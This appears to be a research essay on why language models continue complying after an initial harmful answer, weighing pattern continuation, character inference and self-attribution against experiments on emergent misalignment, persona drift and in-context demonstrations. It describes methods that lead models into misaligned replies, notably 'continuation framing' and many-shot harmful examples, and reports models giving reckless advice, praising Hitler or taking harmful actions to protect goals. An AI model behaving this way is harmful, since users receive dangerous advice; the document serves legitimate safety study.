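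This fits character inference well, but Tan and colleagues also suggest a mechanism that does not depend on character. An instruction that makes a behaviour more likely makes the training examples less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model as a whole. The method also works on behaviours with no moral meaning, such as writing in Spanish or in capital letters. On this view, the context has to predict the behaviour, and describing a character is only one way to do that.

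In another experiment, they first taught a small model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. Telling the model "You are Bob" then worked about as well as directly telling it to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked clearly less well than directly telling it to write in capitals. What a model has learned about a character can therefore substitute for a direct instruction, though not reliably.

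One of the three datasets contains only unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but it still caused some emergent misalignment. This is hard to explain by malice alone. Perhaps the model associates odd tastes with unpleasant people, or perhaps any marked departure from the Assistant's usual manner weakens its usual restraint.

Research on models' internals supports the link to characters, with some complications. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a feature inside GPT-4o that can push the model towards misalignment, and the pretraining documents that activate it most strongly are quotations from morally questionable characters. But in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that relevance in meaning is not enough for training text to cause emergent misalignment. They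 conclude that form also plays an important part, through the structure of the responses or wording typical of a language model.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the harmful training partly erodes the model's ability to tell personas apart. When the trained models filled in questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers in the same role varied more between attempts. That looks more like damage to all of the model's personas than the selection of a harmful one. Both could happen at once, and *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that persona selection does not predict how coherent the new persona will be.

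### From training to a single conversation

Training changes a model's weights, usually with thousands of examples, whereas a first harmful answer only adds one example to the context. Marks and colleagues have a reason to treat the two alike, because both are evidence about the Assistant. They also cite work in which training and examples in the context shifted the same activation directions for traits such as malice. But the evidence from insecure code does not by itself show that one harmful answer in a conversation has the same effect.

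*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* also stresses that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving alarming answers to open-ended questions. This differs from the behaviour to be explained after a breach, when the model answers direct harmful requests. One harmful answer is evidence for two different characters, an assistant that wishes people harm and one that cannot refuse.

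Understanding AI applies the idea to single conversations in its account of *persona drift*, the gradual change of a chatbot's character over a long exchange. At the start, the model strongly assumes that it is playing the Assistant. Once it writes something out of character, such as agreement with a user's false belief, that reply becomes part of the context, and each such reply makes another more likely. Understanding AI explains this by saying that the model predicts each token from its context. But the model would also do that if it were only continuing a pattern, so the explanation describes a drift in character without showing that inference about character causes it.

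Its example of xAI's chatbot Grok has the same difficulty. On 8 July 2025, the version that posts on the social network X began to praise Hitler, and its posts grew worse over sixteen hours. This version had access to users' reactions to its own posts. The version on xAI's website had no such access and never changed in this way. However, xAI had also given the X version new instructions, and users were baiting it. Early in the day, it praised Hitler when provoked but called him a genocidal monster when asked a follow-up question, so it had hardly settled into one character.

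A model's persona could also change mid-conversation without any inference from the first harmful answer. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that post-training creates a *router*, a simple mechanism that selects the model's persona. In their example, developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged, and it learns to switch personas whenever the user seems bored, although none of the personas aims to be engaging. A router could also switch to a more compliant persona when a conversation grows long or the user becomes insistent. The later answers would then all have the same character, but the user's messages would have caused the switch, so deleting the first harmful answer would make no difference.

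The model may instead be following a story. Marks and colleagues mention the television series *Breaking Bad*, whose hero starts out decent and becomes corrupt. A model that takes a conversation for this kind of story might write a second harmful answer because one fits the plot, whatever the Assistant is like at that point. The model would still be inferring something from the text, but it would be inferring where the story is going instead of who is speaking. If it is following a story of corruption, its answers should get worse as the conversation goes on, which they need not do if it has only inferred a lax assistant. The model could also take the breach for the start of a different story, in which the assistant notices its mistake and corrects it, so inferring a character does not by itself settle what that character does next.

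Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their theory is, and one of their observations bears directly on refusal. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening lines of instructions for producing a biological weapon, with no conversation and no Assistant, it always changed the subject. In another test, they gave it an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. It continued the message with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

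Part of a model's resistance to harmful text does not depend on the Assistant speaking, perhaps because the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, or because the model has acquired preferences that belong to no persona. A model could therefore infer from a first harmful answer that this assistant is lax and still refuse the next request. This might be why some models ignored three inserted harmful actions.

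### Reading a character and owning an act

The term "self-concept" covers both character inference and the stronger claim of self-attribution. Character inference only requires the model to infer the assistant's character from the transcript, as it would for anyone else in a text. A novelist finishing someone else's manuscript can likewise work out what a character would do next without identifying with that character. Self-attribution also requires the model to draw conclusions about itself that it would not draw about another assistant that had done the same thing.

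Everything described so far needs only the weaker claim, and an example used by Marks and colleagues shows how much that claim can explain. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. It had turned third-person information about a character into behaviour when speaking as that character. Saying "I" and acting on information about the speaker is therefore not enough to show that a model has a conception of itself.

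Self-attribution also requires some idea of what the self is. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that researchers on AI welfare distinguish the model, the persona and the instance, which is roughly one running conversation. In ChatGPT's account to Shanahan and colleagues, its "I" may mean either the particular instance or ChatGPT as a whole. The choice affects how strongly a harmful answer counts as evidence of character. If the self is this conversation, the harmful answer may be half of everything it has ever done, but if the self is the model in all its conversations, one harmful answer is a tiny part of the record and could easily be an accident of sampling.

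Some researchers on AI identity think that persona selection is too simple an account of self-models. People have some idea of who they are and some evidence of what they have done, and they can reflect on both. This involves inference, but it is not well described as narrowing down a fixed set of possible personalities. A model that could do this might look back at a harmful answer and decide that the user had misled it, that the answer was a mistake, or that the rule was never a good one. Each conclusion would lead to different behaviour at the next request, even though the transcript is the same.

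Direct evidence for this richer view is limited. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Douglas and colleagues (2026) showed that how a model's identity is framed can influence both its behaviour and its self-reports. But changing the description of a fictional character would also change what a model writes for that character.

A model reflecting on a breach would also have little evidence about its own motive, because in ordinary chat it no longer has the reasoning behind its earlier answers. It would have to infer the motive from the transcript, as an outside observer would. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people often judge themselves in this way. Self-attribution would then start with the same reading of the transcript as character inference and add the premise that the model itself was the speaker.

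## Where the accounts predict different results

Under both accounts, a language model only predicts the next token, so that fact can't refute character inference. The accounts differ on how the model calculates the probabilities. One weather forecaster might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% because it rained today, and another might reach the same 70% by tracking a storm on a pressure map. That number alone wouldn't show which method a forecaster used. But if the storm moved off after a rainy day, only the second forecaster would stop forecasting rain. Likewise, distinguishing between the two accounts of continued compliance requires cases where they predict different probabilities.

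### One formula for all three accounts

Pattern continuation, character inference and self-attribution all fit the same formula:

P(next | context) = Σ_z P(next | z, context) × P(z | context)

Here z is something that the context gives evidence about but doesn't state. For each possible value of z, the formula multiplies how likely the next text would be if that value were correct by how probable the context makes that value, then adds up the results. The claim is only that a model's probabilities roughly match this sum, and the model doesn't have to calculate it step by step.

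The accounts differ on what z is. In pattern continuation, z is a fact about the text, such as "requests like this one get answers here". In character inference, z is the sort of speaker the assistant is, and in self-attribution, z is the sort of speaker the model itself is. The formula is compatible with all three, because the laws of probability allow any prediction to be written this way. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a model's whole output as a weighted mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Those parts could come from different sources of training text, with no character behind either.

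The idea that a model infers a hidden variable z from examples draws heavily on *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish" without being told that the task is to name nationalities. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from biographies that a nationality often follows a name, and that it recognises the same structure in the examples. They call such a structure a concept.

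Xie and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions, a language model settles on the right concept as examples accumulate. Each training document must come from a hidden Markov model in which a single concept sets the odds of moving from one hidden state to the next. The language model must have learned the training text perfectly, and the right concept must be among those it learned and distinct enough from the rest. In small trained models, learning from examples failed when the training text contained only one concept, and also when the examples came from a concept that was not in the training text. The concepts in this theory are kinds of document, so it gives no special support to explanations based on characters.

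*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that this result has not been proved for arbitrary prompts in ordinary language, and experiments have found several departures from it. In Xie and colleagues' own small model, accuracy varied by 10–40% with the order of the same four examples. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained small models to fit lines to noisy data. Models trained on few distinct problems treated every new problem as one they had seen, but those trained on more than roughly 16,000 to 33,000 could solve new ones. A chat model might similarly represent a speaker unlike any in its training text, instead of choosing among the characters found there.

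Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave five models all the figures needed to identify an invented protein from a series of test results. Without reasoning, all five strayed far from the correct probabilities after a few results. The newer ones often picked the likeliest protein but gave it too much or too little weight. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact answer when it was switched on. A model reading a transcript might likewise identify the right character but be far too sure of it, so the figures below illustrate the logic and don't predict any real model's behavior. As *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a Bayesian model can still help explain a system that only roughly follows it.

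### Why counting breaches cannot decide

The earlier calculation used a careful Assistant (the refuser), which answers 2% of harmful requests, and a lax one (the complier), which answers 90%. If the complier's starting weight is 1% instead of 5%, the chance of compliance at the first request is 2.9%. One breach raises the complier's weight to 31% and the chance of compliance with the next request to 29.5%. A second breach raises them to 95% and 86%.

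A pattern model with no characters in it can use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of complying divided by the chance of refusing, so 0 means a 50% chance of complying. The log-odds start at −3.52, and each earlier answer to a similar harmful request adds 2.65.

| Breaches so far | Character model | Pattern model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% |
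| 3 | 90% | 99% |

The models differ at the third breach only because the complier's rate of compliance never exceeds 90%. A pattern model with a floor of 2% and a ceiling of 90% can match the character model exactly at every count, because under Bayes' rule, too, each breach adds the same amount to the log-odds that the assistant is a complier. A curve of compliance against the number of breaches therefore cannot show which account is right, however precisely it is measured.

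In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) showed Llama-3.1-8B a varying number of answers typical of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, then asked whether it would say various things. They modelled the log-odds of the persona as a starting value plus an amount that grew with the number of examples, with later examples adding less than earlier ones. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with answers not used to fit it. This fit is not good evidence that Llama was inferring a character, because a formula of the same form also worked for a task with no persona, in which the examples taught the model to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences about finance.

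### What should happen on average

The accounts differ somewhat more clearly in their averages over many conversations. In the character model, a refusal is also evidence, and one refusal lowers the chance of compliance at the next request from 2.88% to 2.09%. If the model draws its own first answer, it complies in 2.88% of conversations, and the risk at the second request is then 29.5%. In the rest it refuses, and the risk falls to 2.09%. The average risk at the second request is still exactly 2.88%, because a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect its own guesses to shift its forecast in a known direction. In a pattern model where breaches raise the next risk but refusals leave it unchanged, the average rises to 3.6%.

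If models followed Bayes' rule, inference from the assistant's own answers could not produce the fall in average safety that Salmani and Lewis found. The fall would have to come from the user's messages.

But models don't reliably follow the rule. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had six models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, continue a series of random results, such as 50 tosses of a biased coin. The expected share of heads should stay the same throughout. Over 25 further tosses, most of the models tested kept it about level, but over 100 they drifted more often. Their own output had changed their predictions, although it contained no new information about the coin. A drift towards compliance under unchanging user messages would therefore count against strictly Bayesian character inference, but not against a rougher version.

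### Changing the topic

The two models' predictions differ widely when the next request is on an unrelated subject. Suppose that after two breaches about medicines, the user makes a harmful request whose similarity to the earlier ones is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the pattern model, each breach then adds only a tenth of its usual amount to the log-odds of compliance. The log-odds are −3.52 + 2 × 0.265 = −2.99, which gives a chance of about 5%. The character model still gives 86% if the complier is lax about harmful requests in general.

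Both figures depend on assumptions that are not part of either account. If the complier's starting weight is split evenly between an assistant that is lax only about medicines and one that is lax in general, the self-concept model gives a 44% chance of compliance on the unrelated request. The pattern model also gives 44% if the similarity is 0.62 instead of 0.1. A researcher who chooses the breadth of the trait or the degree of similarity after seeing the result can make either account fit.

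To avoid this, researchers have to measure similarity separately from compliance, and Armstrong has shown one way to do it. For each yes-or-no question, he compared a model's activations after a "yes" with those after a "no", which gave one direction per question. The similarity between two questions' directions helped predict how much an answer to one would shift the answer to the other, even for subjects he had not used to choose where in the model to measure. The rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models.

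The measurement has to use the same instructions as the test. When Armstrong told one small Qwen model to answer as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of question pairs in which a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely rose from 12% to 81%. A change of persona might explain that increase, which a fixed degree of similarity between questions cannot, but the instructions could also have changed how the model handles the task.

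The accounts also differ on how harmless answers in the context affect the risk that the assistant complies with another harmful request. In the character model, these answers should not change the risk, because refusers and compliers both answer harmless requests. A pattern model that adds up examples predicts a slight rise, because the assistant has answered more requests. A pattern model that averages over examples predicts a fall, because harmful answers make up a smaller share of the examples.

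Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed harmful and harmless answers in the demonstrations. Adding the harmless answers reduced harmful compliance in two models, slightly raised it in a third and had no clear effect in a fourth. They suggest that in the first two models, the harmless answers reinforced the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. That is possible, but averaging over the demonstrations would produce the same reduction without a persona. No single version of either account predicts all four results.

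### Changing why the assistant complied

The accounts predict different results when the earlier harmful answers were compelled. A compelled breach is no evidence of a lax character, just as insecure code written on request is no evidence of malice. In the worked example, two breaches have a large effect because the complier is 45 times as likely as the refuser to answer. If something had compelled those answers, both characters would have been equally likely to give them. The weights would then stay at 99% for the refuser and 1% for the complier, and the chance of compliance with the next, uncompelled request would still be 2.9%. The pattern model would still predict 86%, because its context would contain the same two answers.

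Even partial compulsion makes a difference. If the refuser would have given in half the time and the complier 90% of the time, two breaches raise the risk only to 4.8%.

This prediction requires the model to recognise the compulsion from the transcript. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) inserted a model's first choice, and the model then acted harmfully about 98% of the time after a harmful choice and 3% after a refusal. The model had not made that choice freely, but a choice inserted under its own label looks like any other, so character inference predicts no protection in such a case. Pattern continuation also needs an assumption, because the words that reveal the compulsion are part of the text. If the next request lacks those words, it is less similar to the earlier ones, and that alone could remove some of the effect.

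The two accounts can predict different effects when a model disavows a harmful answer after giving it. In the self-concept account, suppose a refuser who has slipped retracts the answer 80% of the time, while a complier does so 5% of the time. A retraction after one breach then lowers the risk of another harmful answer from 29.5% to 4.4%. If compliers retract as often as refusers, the retraction doesn't change the risk. In the pattern model, the harmful answer stays in the context, and the retraction adds a little text that resembles a refusal. The model might even continue the pattern by answering the next request and then apologising.

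### Changing the words and the speaker

Rewording the earlier exchange while keeping its meaning should weaken an effect that depends on copying words. It should not change an effect that comes from character inference, or from a version of pattern continuation based on meaning. Researchers also have to measure compliance separately from imitation, because Dai and Patel found that some models copied the format of earlier answers even while refusing, and others complied without copying it.

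Another test keeps the wording of the earlier answers but attributes them to a different speaker. On a simple pattern account, the effect should hardly change, because a speaker's label is only a few tokens, though it could weaken if attention heads use the label to find the passage to continue. On character inference, the effect should weaken because one speaker's conduct reveals little about another's, unless the model takes them for the same kind of assistant. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the importance of such labels differs between models, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

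Self-attribution and character inference predict different results when the first harmful answer comes from another assistant of exactly the same kind. Character inference predicts nearly the same effect as if the model had given the answer itself, because either answer is equally good evidence about the model's character. Under self-attribution, the model draws conclusions specific to itself, so its own harmful answer should have a larger effect.

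A researcher could also test this difference by showing the model a harmful answer from another speaker and having it predict whether that speaker will comply with the next request. Pattern continuation and character inference both predict that the forecast chance of compliance will rise about as much as the model's own compliance does after the same harmful answer, whereas self-attribution predicts that the two increases will differ. The comparison is fair only if the model expects the same behavior from both speakers at the start. Training may have led it to expect much better behavior from the Assistant than from a stranger, and the same harmful answer would then lead to different forecasts without any self-attribution.

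After a harmful answer, a researcher could also ask the model to describe the assistant. This question does not resemble a harmful request, so pattern continuation predicts little change in the description. Character inference predicts a less favourable description, if the model can report what it has inferred. Self-attribution predicts that the model will judge itself differently from another assistant with the same record.

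In the table, "effect" means the rise in compliance that the earlier breaches cause, and an asterisk marks a prediction that needs an assumption beyond the account itself.

| What changes | Pattern continuation | Character inference | Self-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: same meaning, new words | Smaller effect* | Same effect | Same effect |
| Topic: next request is unrelated | Little effect* | Same effect* | Same effect* |
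| Author label: another speaker gave the answers | Same effect* | Smaller effect* | Smaller effect, even if the other speaker is the same kind of assistant |
| Compulsion: any assistant would have complied | Same effect* | No effect* | No effect* |
| Disavowal: the assistant takes the answer back | Slightly smaller effect* | Much smaller effect* | Much smaller effect* |
| Self-description after a breach | Little change* | Less favourable* | Less favourable, and different from its view of another assistant with the same record* |
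| Forecast of another speaker's next turn after the same breach | Rises as much as the model's own compliance* | Rises as much as the model's own compliance* | Rises by a different amount* |

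## Testing by keeping the words and changing who said them and why

Researchers can test several of these predictions by keeping the wording of a set of harmful answers the same and changing only how they present them to the model. The answers can appear as an assistant's earlier replies, as passages in a document or as the output of a search tool.

Such a test needs harmful text that changes a model's behaviour without training. Betley and colleagues put up to 256 examples of insecure code in GPT-4o's context and found no emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026), Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues did find it in newer models. They showed each of eleven models sixteen ordinary questions about money, health or sport with reckless answers, then asked about something else. Without the examples, the models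 gave almost no harmful answers. With them, Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers 21% of the time, and 24% when the examples were only common false beliefs. Most other models had much lower rates, and two gave no harmful answers. Reasoning before answering did not protect the models, although it did in the running-sum task.

Afonin and colleagues explain this as a conflict between answering safely and following the context, both of which training teaches. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to prioritise the context raised its rate from 24% to 41%, and telling it to prioritise safety cut the rate to 1%. But "following the context" could mean several things. Each example had labels for the question and the response, and the text ended with an empty response for the model to fill in, so the model was both reading harmful text and being cued to write more of it.

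### Examples to follow and evidence to consult

Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of reading harmful answers from the effect of being cued to give another. They drew ten separate sets of eight harmful answers from each of two collections, one of risky financial advice and one of reckless advice about extreme sports. In the demonstration version, the model saw each question with its answer, followed by an empty slot for its own answer. In the document version, it saw the same answers, word for word and in the same order, but as passages to consult and without the questions. The model then had to answer one of 64 questions, most of them on other subjects.

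Claude Opus 4.8 scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excluded gibberish. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned replies 30.6% of the time after demonstrations with the financial advice and 32.3% after those with the sports advice. After documents, the rate was below 1% for both. The gaps were 30.0 and 31.6 points, with margins of error of about ten points either way. For each subject, all ten sets of answers showed a gap in the same direction, which would happen about once in 500 tries if the framing made no difference.

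One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After demonstrations, Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home, but after documents, it suggested learning some of the language and getting to know people.

Some of the 64 questions were about money or physical danger, where bad advice might carry over simply because the subject was similar. Liu and colleagues sorted the questions without looking at the results and removed every one involving finance, physical risk, medicine, illegality or a person in acute distress. On the remaining 35, the rates were 28.6% after finance demonstrations and 1.1% after finance documents, compared with 31.4% and 1.4% for sports. But about two in five of these questions showed no increase.

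Two people also labelled 320 of the replies without knowing which version had produced them. They agreed on 98%, and a third person settled the rest. In the final labels, 31.3% of the replies after financial demonstrations were misaligned, and none were after financial documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% after demonstrations and 1.3% after documents. The gap is therefore not an artifact of the automatic judge, which missed about 15% of the replies that people considered misaligned.

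### What turns harmful text into a model to follow

Unlike the documents, the demonstrations also had questions, labels and an empty slot. To find out which of these mattered, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial answers to Gemini in eight ways and collected 128 replies for each.

| How the same advice appeared | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations with an empty slot to fill | 37.5% |
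| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers, no invitation to continue | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an invitation to continue | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an invitation to continue | 68.0% |

The invitation was to keep the pattern, style, attitude and decision rule of the earlier answers. This is *continuation framing*, which presents text as behaviour to carry on instead of information to consult. With the invitation, the model gave misaligned replies about two-thirds of the time even when it was given documents, but it gave very few when it was given an assistant's own log without the invitation.

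This is strong evidence against crude copying. The plain documents can't rule it out, because they lacked the labels that attention heads might match. But the versions labelled as bad examples or other people's cases had almost no effect even though they kept the question-and-answer layout and all the harmful wording, so the model must have been using the meaning of those labels. A subtler pattern account is still possible, in which the label is part of the pattern and a list of bad examples is no precedent for giving another harmful answer.

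Liu and colleagues also tested whether the invitation alone caused misaligned replies. They wrote safe advice on the same subjects, matching each harmful answer's length to within two words, and presented both kinds as documents with and without the invitation. Gemini gave misaligned replies at a high rate only when the advice was harmful and the invitation was included. In that condition, 54.3% of replies to the 35 unrelated questions were misaligned for both finance and sports. The rate was 0% for safe advice with the same invitation. For harmful advice without it, the rate was 0% for finance and 1.4% for sports.

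A description of a misaligned persona also produced misaligned replies without any examples. In a further test on all 64 questions, it did so 68.8% of the time for finance and 42.2% for sports, compared with 66.4% and 53.9% for harmful documents with the invitation. One would expect similar rates if the model had reduced the eight answers to a description of a character and acted on that, but also if it was following the user's instructions, whether the user described bad behaviour or pointed to examples of it.

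Liu and colleagues raise this second explanation themselves. If a model is simply following instructions, a request to continue harmful behaviour should produce harm and a request to continue safe behaviour should not. Rates also fell from 40–56% to zero when a system message, which ranks above the user's, instructed Gemini to treat the passage as untrusted evidence. So the results from versions with an explicit invitation or a described persona are weak evidence about whether a model infers character when nobody has told it whom to imitate.

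The demonstrations are more informative because they contained no such instruction. They still led to bad advice on subjects they didn't cover, which is hard to explain by similarity of topic. The model must have picked up something more general, such as recklessness, which could be a trait of the speaker or a property of the text.

### Assistant turns and tool output

All of these versions were typed out as text, whereas in a real conversation the assistant's earlier answers appear under its own role label. Liu and colleagues built conversations in which eight harmful answers, with the same wording and order, appeared either as the assistant's previous turns or as results returned by a tool, the way search results reach a chatbot. The final user message was either neutral or asked the model to continue the earlier pattern. They used 35 new questions, chosen to draw out bad traits, and three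 sets of harmful answers, so each figure below is based on 105 replies.

| Model and subject | Assistant history, neutral | Assistant history, invited to continue | Tool output, neutral | Tool output, invited to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
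| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

With a neutral message, both models almost always answered well, even though eight earlier harmful answers were labeled as the assistant's. This result counts against the idea that self-attribution is automatic, and nearly as much against the simplest form of character inference, since eight reckless answers in a row are good evidence that the speaker is reckless.

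The low rates are more surprising because typed-out demonstrations led Gemini to give misaligned replies to the same 35 questions 53–68% of the time across four different layouts, compared with at most 4.8% after real assistant turns. The comparison is not exact because other details of the two experiments differed, but a mock transcript evidently influenced Gemini far more than an apparent record of its own conduct.

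Either account can explain this with an extra assumption. Under character inference, a typed-out transcript introduces a speaker the model knows nothing else about, so eight answers largely determine the character it infers. In a real conversation, the speaker is the Assistant, and training has made the model expect good conduct from the Assistant so firmly that eight answers hardly change that expectation. Under pattern continuation, the transcript looks like a worksheet, where the examples define the task, while chat training has taught the model to treat each new user message as a separate task. A model could have learned to treat the two formats differently in this way without ever learning a character for the Assistant.

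The invitation revealed a difference between the models. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the speaker by subtracting the rise that the invitation caused after tool output from the rise it caused after assistant turns. For Gemini, the result was 2.9 points for finance and zero for sports, compared with 34.3 and 17.1 points for Grok.

Gemini's result appears to match the simple pattern account's prediction that the speaker should not matter. But the margins of error allow a difference of up to 16 points in either direction, and errors by the automatic judge may have hidden a difference. In a later check, a person rated all eleven sampled Gemini replies to the invitation as misaligned, while the judge had flagged only two. The sample deliberately included hard cases, so it can't be used to estimate the true rate. If the true rates were close to 100% for both kinds of history, there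 would have been little room for the speaker to affect them.

Grok's result fits character inference better, since a tool's output reveals nothing about the assistant's character. But Grok may simply have learned to distrust text that arrives through tools, as developers often train models to do because outsiders can plant instructions there. In one reply that Liu and colleagues print, Grok declined to "continue this pattern" after tool output, so it had recognised the pattern. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. After correction for the number of tests, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 9.4% for finance and 6.3% for sports, above the usual 5% threshold.

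Even a reliable difference between assistant and tool would not distinguish character inference from self-attribution, because a tool has no character to infer. A better comparison would be a second assistant of the same kind giving the same answers, which Liu and colleagues did not include.

### Other models and other outcomes

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies after either demonstrations or documents. Liu and colleagues collected only 32 replies per version from these models and did not include them in the experiment with tool output. A model that misbehaved 5% of the time would give no misaligned replies in a set of 32 about one time in five, so the result rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but not a small one. Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect with false beliefs and almost none with financial advice. Several open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no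 consistent gap, even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

More examples did not always have more effect on Gemini. With financial demonstrations, about 40% of its coherent replies were misaligned after two, four or eight examples, but only 8% after 64, as refusals became more common. Neither pattern continuation nor character inference alone predicts this decline, because more examples both lengthen the pattern and add evidence of bad character. Perhaps a long run of harmful advice makes the danger easier to recognise. But Liu and colleagues used only one series of examples here, so the particular examples or the length of the text could also have caused the decline.

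The main limitation for explaining continued compliance is that the experiment measured misaligned replies to innocent questions, not further answers to harmful requests. The eight answers in the context also differed from the usual breaches, because the people asking had wanted good advice. An assistant that gives dangerous advice to someone who wanted help seems careless or malicious, while one that answers a harmful request may only be too obliging. A model could infer that the assistant is too obliging and keep answering harmful requests, yet still give excellent advice about loneliness.

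A smaller experiment suggests that bad behaviour persists more easily on the original subject. Liu and colleagues had Gemini answer questions about finance and sport using retrieved documents, some harmful and some safe. When Gemini was told to treat the documents as evidence, 1.0% of its answers about finance and 2.6% of those about sport were unsafe. These figures rose to 18.8% and 54.5% when it was told to follow the behaviour shown in the documents. With the same instruction, the financial documents produced coherent misaligned replies only 2.7% of the time on the full set of 64 questions. Again, though, the questions were innocent and the instruction was explicit.

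Salmani and Lewis measured repeated answers to harmful requests and found that safety declined even though no experimenter asked the model to keep up a pattern. But their simulated user may have implicitly invited the model to continue, as a person does by asking for the next step after receiving part of a harmful answer. If continuation framing matters as much in such conversations as it did for Gemini, part of the decline may come from users building on earlier harmful answers. A researcher could check this by following the same harmful answer with either a request that refers back to it or an equally harmful one that does not.

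### A direction that tracks the effect without controlling it

Liu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside a model, GPT-OSS-20B. They presented harmful and safe advice with and without the invitation to continue and recorded the model's activations. They took the change the invitation made to the activations when the advice was harmful and subtracted the change it made when the advice was safe. The difference gave them an activation direction associated specifically with being invited to continue harmful behaviour.

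The direction passed the first test. It tracked the same combination on questions that weren't used to find it, and a direction found with financial advice also tracked the combination for sports. In both cases, the direction did better than all 100 random directions. But a direction can track a behaviour without causing it.

To test whether this direction caused the misaligned replies, Liu and colleagues changed the model's activations along it while the model was answering. If it did, the replies should have become rarer the more the direction was reduced. The rate of misaligned replies was 20.3% with no change, 12.5% after a small reduction, 12.5% after a larger one and 18.8% after the largest. Changing random directions, or directions associated with content or style, had effects of similar size. Strengthening the direction lowered the rate to 9.4%, although it should have raised it.

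They therefore make no causal claim about the direction. In Armstrong's work on yes-or-no questions, by contrast, removing a single direction eliminated most of the influence of an earlier answer. The failure doesn't rule out an internal representation of character that affects the replies, because it could lie in another part of the model or be spread over many directions. But it leaves the models' replies as the only evidence for continuation framing, and such replies are compatible with pattern continuation, character inference and plain obedience.

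### Whether it matters whose answer it was

Questions with no moral content allow a cleaner test of authorship, because refusals don't interfere. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*. They gave OpenAI models short series of numbers that more than one rule could explain. For example, the series 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under one of their rules and with 15 under another. They asked for the next number in one conversation and for the rule in a separate one. The two answers matched 67–82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 9–15% expected from random choices among valid answers.

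Bartsch and colleagues then told the models to answer as different speakers, or to choose at random when several answers were possible. The models stayed about as consistent as before. Training may have given the model a stable habit of using one rule over the others in both conversations, whichever speaker it was told to be. This is a simpler explanation than a stable self beneath the roles. The model never saw its first answer when giving the second, so it could not have been trying to agree with itself, and the result doesn't show how an earlier act influences a later one.

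Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether seeing its own earlier answer makes a model less likely to change it. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and chose again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. When the researchers told it that the visible answer had come from a different model of similar size, the effect disappeared, with changes 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

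Repetition of earlier text does not easily explain this result on its own, because the answer was still visible to the model. Kumaran and colleagues also ruled out blind copying with a simple task about even numbers. When they replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one, the model changed it about three-quarters of the time. They conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. Character inference might also explain the difference, since one model's answer is weak evidence of what another would say. Either way, keeping an answer about a city is quite different from answering a new harmful request.

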